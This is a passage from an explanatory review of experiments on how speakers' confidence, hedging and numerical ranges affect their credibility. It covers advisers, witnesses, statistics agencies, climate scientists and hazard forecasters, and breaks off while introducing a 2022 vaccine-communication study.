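Participants in the witness experiments only had to form an opinion of fictional people. In the weight-guessing task used by Sah and colleagues, participants could win money by using the advice well. Their first study had the same four kinds of scripted adviser as their second (confident or tentative, right or wrong), but its 184 participants judged ten photographs and saw the correct weight after each of the first five. For the last five, the adviser gave correct advice without stating any confidence, and participants no longer saw the correct weights. Participants then rated the adviser's credibility.

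In the second study, another 120 people got free feedback on their adviser after each of five photographs. The table shows the average credibility ratings from both groups.

| Adviser | First study | Second study, free feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Tentative and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Tentative and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Confident and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Confident advisers scored about two points higher when they were right than when they were wrong, compared with about one point for tentative advisers. Among advisers who turned out to be right, tentative ones scored only a third of a point lower than confident ones in the first study, and the difference in the second was too small to be significant.

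However, confident advisers who were wrong did not lose more influence than tentative ones who were wrong. In the first study, the weight of advice was 0.84 for advisers who had been right and 0.54 for those who had been wrong, and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference in either case. Participants thought less of a confident adviser who had been wrong but followed the advice about as much as a tentative adviser's.

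Sah and colleagues suggest that their measure of influence may be less reliable than the ratings, or that it may pick up reactions people are not aware of. Participants also had nobody else to ask and believed the adviser had seen full-body pictures, so even an adviser who had been wrong five times might have seemed better informed than the participants themselves. In the witness experiments, by contrast, participants could turn to a rival witness.

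The ratings also suggest that listeners give confident speakers only partial credit before knowing whether they are right. Confident advisers averaged 3.54 without feedback, well below the 4.41 they received when participants could see that they were right.

### Confidence as a commitment

Listeners lose trust in a speaker who was wrong because they have learned something about that speaker. In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud, Clément and colleagues propose that this loss of trust also helps to keep communication honest. Speakers can mislead listeners, so listeners need some reason to believe them. A speaker can provide one by committing to a message, which means accepting a penalty, such as a damaged reputation, if the message proves unreliable. Vullioud and colleagues suggest that speakers commit themselves more strongly when they express more confidence.

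The risk of being proved wrong could keep speakers honest even when their interests conflict with their listeners'. Suppose a used-car dealer earns an extra £300 by sounding certain about a car, but loses £2,000 in future business if the car breaks down. An honest dealer, who sounds certain only about cars with a 5% chance of breaking down, loses an average of £100 per car in future business and still comes out £200 ahead. A dealer who bluffs about cars with a 40% chance of breaking down loses an average of £800 per car and ends up £500 behind.

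Customers then have good reason to believe a dealer who sounds certain. But if other customers learn about only one breakdown in four, and the dealer loses business only in those cases, the bluffer's average loss falls to £200 and bluffing pays again.

In three experiments, Vullioud and colleagues gave participants the same advice from two people, one confident and one not. Participants were more likely to follow the confident adviser. When the advice turned out to be bad, they came to trust the unconfident adviser more, even though both had been equally wrong.

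In the third and fourth experiments, participants choosing between advisers who differed in confidence followed the more confident one, while those choosing between advisers who differed in competence followed the more competent one. After the advice failed, the confident adviser lost more trust than the competent one.

Vullioud and colleagues had predicted that advisers trusted for their confidence would lose more trust after an error than advisers trusted for their competence, because listeners who rely on competence have not relied on the adviser's personal assurance. But the same result could occur if listeners were judging calibration, or how well an adviser's confidence matches their accuracy. A plumber's qualifications are still evidence of skill after one mistake, whereas the mistake directly undermines the value of the plumber's certainty. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence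 for the greater loss of trust than for commitment as its cause.

The commitment account connects confidence with other kinds of promise. Pozzi, Bangerter and Mazzarella (2024) distinguish trusting people to tell the truth from trusting them to do what they agreed to, and argue that commitment is crucial to both. They cite several experiments, including those by Vullioud and colleagues, in which people who broke a commitment seemed less trustworthy afterwards.

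### Overconfident people who keep their status

Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found no status penalty for exposed overconfidence in three studies. According to Tenney and colleagues, the researchers measured overconfidence as it arose naturally in groups, or manipulated it through tone of voice and posture. People who displayed confidence initially gained higher status. Even after observers received clear, objective information about everyone's performance, they gave overconfident people no less status than people who had judged their own abilities accurately.

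Status is not the same as credibility, since people may look up to a colleague but still want to check that colleague's next claim. But this difference in what the researchers measured probably doesn't explain the whole conflict. The conflicting results also didn't come from rival groups of researchers, since Moore also worked on the study by Sah and colleagues, published the same year. In 2019, Moore and Anderson joined Tenney, who had worked on the witness experiments, to look for an explanation.

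Tenney and colleagues noticed that the witnesses had put their confidence into words, while the people in the status studies had mostly shown it by their manner. Listeners can't tell from a loud voice or a relaxed posture whether a speaker is 60% or 95% sure, or which claim the confidence concerns. If the speaker turns out to be wrong, an admirer can reply that the speaker never claimed to be certain. Tenney and colleagues call this plausible deniability.

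In their first experiments, participants guessed emotions from photographs of faces. They then chose one of two candidates as a partner for a second round, in which the pair's average score would affect their chance of a prize. Some participants read the candidates' statements about a practice round. The confident candidate claimed to have done better than the vast majority, and the cautious one expected to have scored below average.

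Other participants watched short videos in which the candidates talked only about themselves, such as where they came from. The confident man spread his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke in a confident voice, while the cautious one leaned forward, looked down and spoke softly. Participants chose a candidate, learned that both had done equally poorly, and chose again. The table shows how many wanted the confident candidate before and after they saw the results.

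| Candidates | Participants | Confident in words: before | After | Confident in manner: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, online | 444 | 68% | 40% | 69% | 67% |
| Men, online, guessing ages instead | 201 | 59% | 36% | 69% | 66% |
| Women, online | 311 | 69% | 38% | 71% | 66% |
| Men, in the laboratory | 256 | 60% | 37% | 66% | 65% |

The pattern was the same in the laboratory version, where participants met the candidates in person instead of watching videos, and both candidates' results were average instead of poor.

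A confident manner seemed to protect a speaker who was wrong almost completely in these choices, but not in the ratings. In the first experiment, the average rating of the man who was confident in words fell from 4.39 to 2.80 on a six-point scale. The rating of the man who was confident in manner fell nearly as far, from 4.12 to 2.82.

The cautious candidates differed much more. The one who had said he probably scored below average stayed at 3.19, while the one who had only looked timid fell from 3.07 to 2.45. Much of the reversal therefore came from participants crediting a candidate who had correctly predicted a poor result. The online experiment with women found the same pattern. In the laboratory, however, the man who was confident in words lost clearly more than the one who was confident in manner (0.89 points against 0.41).

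### Why manner is harder to hold against a speaker

Tenney and colleagues tested the deniability explanation in three further experiments. In the first, 462 participants learned that both candidates had done poorly and then read that both denied ever having been confident. They rated how credible the denial was and how much they trusted each man. The combined rating for the confident candidate was 3.63 out of 6 when he had shown confidence only through his manner, and 2.33 when he had stated it.

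In the next experiment, participants watched a video of a man tapping answers into a tablet, either nodding and moving fluidly or shaking his head and hesitating. Tenney and colleagues used the same videos throughout, but told some participants that he was doing the practice round of the emotion task and others that he was rating products online.

The share of participants who chose the confident man fell from 83% to 47% when the task in the video was the one on which he later scored poorly, but only from 77% to 63% when it was the unrelated task. Since all participants had watched the same behaviour, the difference must come from what they thought he was confident about. A confident manner therefore does not protect a speaker who is shown to be wrong when everyone can see which claim he was confident about.

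In the last experiment, 302 students watched two advisers who each made two business decisions, one of which succeeded and one of which failed. One adviser was confident about both decisions, and the other was confident about one and hesitant about the other. The share of students who thought the confident adviser was better at the job fell from 83% to 45% when the videos had sound, from 71% to 42% when students also read a statement of each adviser's confidence, and from 73% to 56% when the sound was off.

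The students also said which adviser they would believe about a further decision. With the sound on, 62% chose the cautious adviser, and with both sound and the written statements, 68% did. With the sound off, 57% chose the confident adviser, which is not significantly more than half.

Students who watched without sound also thought the confident adviser was somewhat less sure of his decisions. When Tenney and colleagues adjusted for this, the difference between the silent videos and the ones with written statements was no longer significant, which is a reason for caution about the size of the effect. But the result fits the explanation, because doubt about how sure a speaker was of a particular claim makes a denial plausible.

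The earlier calculation can include this doubt. Suppose the plumber only looked confident, and the homeowner thinks the claim about this wall was equally likely to be confident or tentative. Both types of plumber get 40% of tentative claims wrong. An overclaimer also gets 40% of confident claims wrong, so the overall error rate is 40%. A calibrated plumber gets only 5% of confident claims wrong, which brings the average to 22.5%. The error therefore raises the chance that the plumber is an overclaimer from 50% to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.225), or 64%, instead of 89%.

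### When listeners change sides

Listeners can turn against a confident speaker only if they notice an error. Confidence itself makes this less likely. Participants who had to pay for feedback bought less of it when their adviser sounded sure. Following the advice can also hide the mistake. If a confident plumber says a pipe is fine, the homeowner leaves the wall closed and may not notice the leak for months. Sah and colleagues add that people struggle to assess the predictions of political candidates and management consultants, which are often vague, depend on many conditions and take too long to come true or fail.

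A confident speaker's credibility depends on whether the audience believes a claim has been shown wrong, even if it hasn't been. For example, a homeowner who opens the wrong section of wall and finds a dry pipe may lose faith in a plumber who was right about the leak.

The listener also has to connect the error to the speaker and to a claim the speaker was confident about. Speakers can weaken this connection both before and after the error is exposed. Tenney and colleagues suggest that an overconfident person can regain deniability by attacking the people who report the error, such as by calling test results inaccurate or a news report fake. They also suspect that strangers, such as job applicants and presidential candidates, benefit more from a bold manner than familiar colleagues do. A longtime colleague may know how the speaker behaves when really certain.

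Finally, the listener has to compare how sure the speaker was with whether the speaker was right, which young children may find difficult. In 2011, Tenney and colleagues tested five- and six-year-olds and adults in four experiments for *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*. Both groups used speakers' confidence and accuracy to judge their credibility, but only adults marked speakers down when their confidence didn't match their accuracy.

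Children may be more discerning than earlier research suggested. In a later study of 96 four- and five-year-olds, described by the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2014), children watched two adults talk about familiar animals. One hesitantly made true statements, such as guessing that whales live in the water, and the other was overconfident. By age five, children were wary of the overconfident adult.

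Children could have done this just by remembering who had been right, without considering whether each adult's confidence was justified. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue to their credibility* provides stronger evidence from three experiments with 662 children aged 3 to 12. In two of them, children decided whom to learn from using how well each person's confidence had matched their accuracy in the past.

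Adults can also miss a mismatch between confidence and accuracy when it shows up only over many claims. The students who preferred an overconfident financial adviser in Price and Stone's experiments had seen how the stocks performed. Sah and colleagues explain that both advisers predicted the same direction for every stock and were right about 18 of the 24. The overconfident adviser stated probabilities about 15 percentage points higher, for example 80% instead of 65%. Whenever a stock moved as predicted, the higher figure looked better. Neither adviser had claimed certainty, so no single wrong prediction showed that one of them had been too sure.

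## Which expressions of uncertainty cost credibility

Speakers who express uncertainty are harder to prove wrong, but they may seem less credible. How much credibility they lose depends largely on what they present as uncertain.

Expressions of uncertainty can describe either an event or the speaker's own confidence. Someone about to roll a fair die can say "the chance of a six is one in six" and be completely sure of it, even though nobody knows how the die will land. Someone trying to remember the capital of Australia may say "I am not sure" even though the answer is settled.

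Listeners seem to respond to this difference even when the speaker expresses no doubt. The title of *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"*, a paper in *Cognition*, gives its main finding. This may be because "it is certain" implies that anyone who looked would agree, whereas "I am certain" only reports the speaker's state of mind.

### Four ways to describe one risk

Suppose a plumber inspects an old pipe in autumn and wants to warn the homeowner about it. The table compares four things the plumber could say.

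| Sentence | What it commits the plumber to | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "The pipe will burst this winter." | A burst | One winter without a burst |
| "The chance that it will burst is 20%." | About 20 bursts among 100 such pipes | A very different rate across many pipes |
| "The chance is between 10% and 30%." | Between about 10 and 30 bursts among 100 such pipes | A rate well outside the range |
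| "I am not sure, but it might burst." | Only that a burst is possible | Almost nothing |

The first sentence is a categorical claim, a prediction that something will happen with no probability attached. The second and third are probabilistic claims. One winter can't refute either, but a long record can. If 20% is right and the pipes fail independently, between 12 and 28 of 100 pipes will burst more than 95% of the time, so 45 bursts would discredit the plumber.

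The sentences also differ in how much they help the homeowner decide. Suppose a burst would cause £5,000 of damage, and replacing the pipe now costs £600. If the pipe is certain to burst, replacing it saves £4,400. At a 20% chance, the expected damage is £1,000, so replacing the pipe is still worth it. At 10% to 30%, the expected damage is £500 to £1,500, and at the low end waiting is slightly better. "It might burst" doesn't give the homeowner a probability to use in the calculation.

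A plumber who has kept records on hundreds of similar pipes can say "20%" without hesitation, or can say, "I'm not sure, but I think it's about 20%." A plumber who says only "I'm not sure" both leaves out the number and draws attention to the doubt. Experiments that vary these features separately can show which of them reduces credibility.

### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In the first six, people recruited online received advice about that day's basketball or baseball games, predicted the results, and earned more if they were right. The researchers told them each piece of advice came from a different person. The advice was always good because it came from betting markets whose odds match results well.

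In all but one of these studies, the researchers separately varied how confident the adviser sounded and how certain the advice was. Participants then rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020). *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a post on an economics blog, quotes the results for most of the wordings in the table.

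| What the adviser said | Rating compared with a flat prediction |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but..." | Lower |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Lower |
| "I am 57% confident that..." | The same |
| "The Cubs are more likely to win" | Not lower |
| "Between 197 and 217 points" | Not lower |
| "There is a 57% chance that..." | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance that..." | Higher |
| "I am very confident that..." | Higher |

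Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were not sure, as the confidence heuristic predicts. But they did not give lower ratings to advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability, and they were just as likely to follow uncertain advice as certain advice when they made their own predictions. An adviser could therefore say that a game's outcome was uncertain without losing credibility, as long as the adviser did not seem unsure about the advice.

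"I am 57% confident" and "there is a 57% chance" contain the same number, but only the second was rated higher than a flat prediction. This fits the finding in *Cognition* that listeners give less credit to certainty when a speaker presents it as personal. The low rating for "probably" is harder to explain, because "more likely" is just as vague and didn't lower ratings. These results suggest that small differences in wording can affect ratings even when the meaning hardly changes.

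In two further studies, participants chose between two advisers. When one made a flat prediction and the other gave an approximate chance, most participants chose the adviser who gave a chance, with 82.4% doing so when that adviser was second and 83.8% when that adviser was first.

This preference may depend on the subject. Sports fans know that favourites often lose, so an adviser who says a team will win is claiming more than anyone could know. A homeowner who can see a pipe leaking would have no such reason to prefer a plumber who is only 57% sure there is a leak. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* supports this reading, since the reflective thinkers it studied were not wary of high confidence when the situation looked highly certain.

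Participants also viewed probabilities such as 73% or 85% more favourably than those close to 50%, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. This helps to reconcile the results with those of Price and Stone, because both of their financial advisers gave probabilities and students preferred the adviser whose probabilities were more extreme. An adviser may therefore gain by exaggerating a probability, even if replacing it with a false certainty would not help.

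The advisers in the sports studies predicted a winner and gave that team's chance of winning, so the results do not show how listeners respond to a warning that puts the chance of harm at 20%. A homeowner told that a pipe has a 20% chance of failing might take this as a weak warning, or as a fairly confident forecast that the pipe will survive.

### Adding a range to a best guess

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants to test the effect of adding a range to advice. Most participants again predicted sporting results. They made their own estimates and then saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human adviser. For a football game, the model's best guess might be a total of 45 points. Half of the participants saw only that figure, and the others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between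 30 and 60.

In 11 of the 12 studies, participants followed the advice more when it included a range. The difference was usually small, and it was statistically significant in seven of the 11. In the largest football study, participants chose the model's figure over their own 33.1% of the time with a range and 30.4% without one. In another study, participants guessed how many of 100 people had given a particular answer to a survey question. They chose the adviser's figure 34.8% of the time without a range, 40.6% with a 75% range and 40.8% with a wider 95% range.

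Part of the explanation seems to be that a range lets people check their own estimates. In July 2020, participants predicted how many people in the United States would have died of COVID-19 by 1 August. Seeing the model's range raised the weight of advice from 0.49 to 0.56 among those whose first estimate was outside it, but lowered the weight from 0.43 to 0.37 among those whose estimate was inside it, presumably because they could see that their own figure was reasonable.

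However, the participants who saw no range still read that the figure was a "best guess" or "best prediction", which expresses some doubt. These studies therefore compared uncertain estimates with and without a range, but did not compare either with an estimate stated as certain. The ranges were also for quantities, such as points or deaths. The plumber's "between 10% and 30%" is a range for a probability, which is harder to picture, and no single outcome can fall inside or outside it.

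### Uncertainty about published facts

Unlike sports fans, newspaper readers may not expect uncertainty, at least in an official figure. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) studied uncertainty about existing facts, such as how many people are unemployed. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a fifth on the BBC News website.

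In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the estimate and read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows the average ratings, with trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

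| Rating | Estimate only | With a range | With words |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Giving a range made people see the number as less certain but did not significantly reduce their trust in it or in the writers. Expressing the uncertainty in words reduced trust in the number by about a point and trust in the writers by only about a third of a point.

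Losing some trust in a number can be reasonable. Readers who had assumed that the government counts every unemployed person had good reason to rely on the figure less once they learned that it doesn't. An exploratory analysis of the fourth experiment suggests that trust fell for this reason, because how uncertain people thought the number was entirely explained the effect. The verbal warning gave no limits, so readers could imagine a much larger error than the range allowed.

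Readers paid little attention to how large the uncertainty was. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, and changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". None of this significantly changed how uncertain the number seemed. Expressing uncertainty in words again reduced trust in the number, but this time it did not significantly reduce trust in the writers.

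The third experiment compared seven ways of expressing uncertainty about a fall in unemployment of 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but adding the equivalent "±99,000" did, as did giving the range without the central figure. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect, and readers did not notice that it implied uncertainty. Compared with the plain figure, none of the seven wordings significantly reduced trust in the civil servants who produced the statistics.

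In the fourth experiment, a national sample read about migration, a more divisive subject. Saying that the figure "could be higher or lower" lowered trust in the number from 3.90 to 3.28, while neither numerical format made a significant difference. Opponents and supporters of immigration reacted similarly to the uncertainty.

When van der Bles and colleagues combined the four experiments, they found that expressing uncertainty in words reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, while giving a range reduced it by 0.15. Words reduced trust in the source by 0.21 standard deviations, and ranges by a negligible 0.03.

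In the field experiment, BBC News showed visitors one of three versions, chosen at random, of a real article about the British labour market published on 15 October 2019. A short survey was answered by 1,531 of them. The first version said that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, the second said "an estimated 3.9%", and the third added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers of the third version rated the figure as more uncertain than readers of the first (3.56 against 3.31 on a seven-point scale), but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist just as much.

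This is good evidence that a news organisation can print a narrow range without losing its readers' trust, though the readers chose whether to take part and already thought highly of the statisticians. It doesn't show that verbal hedges are harmless outside the laboratory, because the only one BBC News tried was "estimated", which readers in the third experiment had overlooked.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* describes the results from 12 countries. Giving a numerical range slightly reduced trust in the statistics but not in their source, while saying only that the number could be higher or lower reduced trust in both. The difference between numbers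 and vague words is therefore not limited to British readers.

*Paper Summary*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, concludes from the 2020 experiments that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public "is fine". That is fair for facts about the present, but van der Bles and colleagues caution that people may struggle more with uncertainty about the future, which they did not test.

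### Predictions with and without limits

*Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019) tested expressions of uncertainty about the future. In a nationally representative sample of Americans, some people read only the most likely amount of sea-level rise, some also read a worst case, and some also read both a best and a worst case, with wording such as "as little as 1 foot, or as much as 4 feet".

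Giving both the best and worst cases increased people's confidence in the scientists and in their message, but giving only the worst case did not. People may have suspected that scientists who mentioned only the worst case were trying to alarm them. A single limit also gives people less evidence of how well the scientists understand the problem.

Half of the respondents then read a further admission, which Stanford University (2019) quotes: "Storm surge could make the impacts of sea level rise worse in unpredictable ways." In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, Howe and colleagues write that this undermined the benefit of giving the best and worst cases. Scientists who gave the same range were less persuasive when they also said that the full effects could not be known.

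However, the added sentence may also have led readers to think that the predicted range of sea level rise, one to four feet, left out what matters most, which is how much damage the water will do. Their confidence may have dropped because of that omission rather than the uncertainty itself. A plumber would create a similar impression by saying that a pipe has a 10% to 30% chance of bursting and then adding that a hard frost could make the damage much worse than anyone can predict.

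The result also presents scientists with an awkward choice, because some important uncertainties have no limits. Scientists can emphasize the ones that do, as Howe has suggested, but leaving out the others might keep the audience's trust while misleading it about the risk.

### Whether experts can afford to sound unsure

An acknowledged expert might lose little credibility by expressing doubt, because listeners already believe that the expert knows the subject. Karmarkar and Tormala (2010), in *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, went further and proposed that doubt makes experts more persuasive. They suggested that people expect experts to sound sure and non-experts to sound unsure, and that a speaker who breaks this expectation seems more interesting, so people think harder about the message.

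In three experiments with consumers, Karmarkar and Tormala found, as they had predicted, that experts were more persuasive when they expressed uncertainty and non-experts when they expressed certainty. Tormala told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2010) that the experts had expressed "minor doubts" about their opinions. Even on this account, doubt helps only a speaker with strong arguments, because the closer attention it draws would also expose weak ones.

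Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, repeated the second of these experiments, on a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 participants and did not find the pattern. Experts were more persuasive when they sounded certain, by 0.28 standard deviations, the opposite of what Karmarkar and Tormala had predicted. Non-experts were also slightly more persuasive when they sounded certain, by 0.10, but this difference was not significant. Across both kinds of speaker, sounding certain increased persuasiveness by 0.18.

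The failed replication was large and followed the original experiment closely, so experts have little reason to expect that expressing doubt will make them more persuasive. A single failed replication does not rule out the proposal for other subjects or other kinds of expert. Sounding unsure also reduced persuasiveness only modestly in this case, by less than a third of a standard deviation even for experts.

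Torres Vera's *Hitting the brakes on the hype train* summarises a 2022 study by Ratcliff and Wicke in which describing research as certain or uncertain had little effect on trust. But audiences saw the researchers as more objective when they disclosed the uncertainty themselves. The benefit may come from candour about the evidence, which is different from sounding unsure of one's own judgement, as a critic does when unsure about a restaurant.

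### Does hedging lose trust?

Hedging does not generally reduce trust in a source. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies that compared messages with and without uncertainty and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Of these studies, 23 had null results. The media website Reporterzy.info notes that 27 of the 28 experiments used fictitious news texts, so there is much less evidence about how people react to sources they know.

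An average effect near zero can also result from opposite effects that cancel out. In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined 43 articles and analyzed different kinds of uncertainty separately. Admitting gaps in scientific knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting that scientists disagree lowered it by 0.12. Both effects are tiny, but a speaker who says "experts are divided" should expect a slightly less favorable response than one who says "we have not measured this yet".

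The audience's existing beliefs may matter too. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) proposed that uncertainty reduces trust more when the evidence agrees with what people already believe. Supporters of a claim may feel that a hedge weakens their case, while opponents may see it as fair. Van der Bles and colleagues found no such difference in their migration experiment, but they divided people by their attitudes to immigration, not by whether the figure matched their beliefs.

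The claim does fit hedges that express doubt without indicating how much. Saying "I am not sure" made advisers less credible in the sports studies, and "it could be higher or lower" reduced trust in published figures and sometimes in their source. In the sea-level study, an open-ended admission of uncertainty cancelled the benefit of giving a range. The plumber's fourth sentence both draws attention to the plumber's own doubt and sets no limits on the risk.

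A plumber who doesn't know whether a pipe will burst can do better than "I am not sure, but it might". For example, the plumber could say that nobody can judge the pipe from outside, but that between 10% and 30% of pipes that old burst in a hard winter. This is just as honest about the uncertainty, and it presents the doubt as a fact about old pipes instead of a failing of the plumber.

Keeping the audience's trust does not guarantee that people will act. In *Navigating doubt*, a 2026 experiment, uncertainty about a new medicine made people think it was less effective and made them less willing to accept it. The reason for the uncertainty did not affect either result, or how credible the message seemed. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite evidence that patients may prefer experts who add a clear recommendation to a forecast. A homeowner who hears "between 10% and 30%" may believe the plumber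 and still want to know whether to replace the pipe.

The other danger is that speakers will use numbers they can't justify. In one of their 2023 studies, Gaertig and Simmons gave some participants good predictions and others predictions with random errors added. Participants followed the good advice more often, but adding a range had about the same effect in both groups. A plumber with no records might gain as much from saying "10% to 30%" as one who had counted burst pipes.

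## How public warnings fare after false alarms and revisions

In the witness and adviser experiments, researchers told listeners that a confident speaker had been wrong, but people who hear a public warning often have to work that out for themselves. They also usually can't switch to another source, because the same agency will issue the next warning.

A public warning system can fail by warning of an event that doesn't happen (a false alarm) or by not warning of one that does (a miss). An agency that warns more readily will have fewer misses but more false alarms, and many officials worry about a "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. Mackie (2016) notes in *'Deaf Ears'* that this worry may tempt agencies to play down a threat or delay a warning.

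Evidence from real emergencies is mixed. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites field research in which residents often gave earlier false alarms as a reason for staying put during a hurricane, but also a 1991 analysis by Baker, which suggests that most people who evacuate unnecessarily would do so again. Even after a warning of "certain death", 40% of residents ignored mandatory orders to evacuate before Hurricane Ike in 2008. Nobody knows how many would have stayed after a milder warning, so experiments are needed to separate the effects of certainty and false alarms.

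### False alarms about icy roads

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide whether to salt a town's roads. According to LeClerc's dissertation, which gives the details, the analysis covered 354 students, who played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 nights. Each night they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature, and most also saw advice from a computer program on whether to salt. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%, because 20% of $5,000 is $1,000.

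LeClerc varied how often false alarms occurred by changing how high the chance of freezing had to be before the program advised salting. Half of the students who got advice also saw that chance as a percentage. The table shows how each version of the program performed and how much students trusted the forecasts on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Program advised salting at | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Cost of always following it | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and percentage |
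|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

The advice that was cheapest to follow called for salting on 45 nights, and 29 of those (64%) were false alarms. When a precaution costs much less than the harm it prevents, good warnings will often be false alarms, and an agency that tries to avoid false alarms will give worse advice.

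Students trusted the forecasts more when there were fewer false alarms, but their trust was a poor guide to the quality of the advice. They trusted the 40% version more than the 10% version, although following the 40% version would have cost $14,000 more. They complied most with the 20% and 30% versions.

Showing students the probability as a percentage improved their decisions and increased their trust and compliance. Among students who got warnings based on the 20% threshold, it clearly improved decisions and compliance, but the gain in trust fell just short of significance. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% without showing the percentage did not significantly change decisions, trust or compliance. An agency worried that false alarms will lead people to ignore its warnings would therefore do better to publish the probability than to issue fewer warnings.

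The percentage may have helped because students knew from it what to expect. Someone who reads "apply salt, 25% chance of freezing" knows that three such nights in four will stay above freezing, so a mild night doesn't show that the advice was bad.

However, false alarms made up between 53% and 68% of the warnings in every version, and trust was low throughout. The experiment can't show how people would react if a usually accurate agency began raising false alarms. The students also had 60 nights to learn from, whereas a town may face a volcanic eruption once in a century.

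Probabilities can also discourage people from acting. In earlier versions of the task, when the chance of freezing was about 17% to 23%, students who saw that chance salted less than those who saw only a temperature, even though salting was worthwhile.

### When an "unlikely" event happens

Agencies may have more to fear from failing to warn than from false alarms. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026), people later judged the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière, a volcano in Guadeloupe, justified even though the feared eruption never came. Failures to warn before the eruptions of Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019 drew lasting criticism.

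Instead of issuing a warning or staying silent, an expert can say that a disaster is possible but unlikely. Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, tested what happens to the expert's credibility if the disaster then occurs. In their first experiment, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast about whether lava would travel 3.5 kilometres. Depending on the version, the volcanologist called this "unlikely", gave it a "20% likelihood", or used both expressions, in either order. Participants rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness, learned that the lava had travelled further than that distance, and rated the volcanologist again.

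The volcanologist lost credibility in every version, the most after saying "unlikely" and the least after giving only the numerical likelihood. Even when the number followed the word in brackets, as in "unlikely (20% likelihood)", the volcanologist lost significantly more credibility than with the number alone.

In a second experiment, with 243 people and forecasts about floods and forest fires, experts who said "unlikely" again fared worst. Those who said "10–30% likelihood" fared about as well as those who said 20%. In a third experiment, with 246 people, narrowing the range to 15–25% made no significant difference.

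A single event did not prove any of these forecasts wrong. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, so listeners feel misled when it does. In earlier research, people saw a chart of past outcomes and then completed a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance greater than any on the chart, so they seemed to take "unlikely" to mean nearly "impossible".

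The change in credibility did not clearly affect what people said they would do. The format of the forecast made no significant difference to whether participants would evacuate the city next time or, in the second experiment, to how much they would pay for home insurance.

Using numbers doesn't always protect a forecaster's credibility. In *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* (2017), the same researchers also tested a "likely" event that did not happen, which is closer to a false alarm, and found no difference between words and numbers. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, reproduced the advantage of numbers when a low-probability event occurred, but found that forecasters who used words were judged more credible when it did not.

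A forecaster who describes 20% risks as "unlikely" may therefore gain a little credibility four times out of five and lose more the fifth time. That may be worthwhile when forecasting a restaurant's weekend bookings, but it probably isn't for floods and eruptions, because people get hurt the fifth time and ask why nobody warned them.

### Announcements that new evidence contradicts

Officials also have to revise what they have told the public as evidence accumulates. In November 2020, before most people had heard how well the COVID-19 vaccines worked, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 people in the United Kingdom to imagine a government representative announcing a new vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022).

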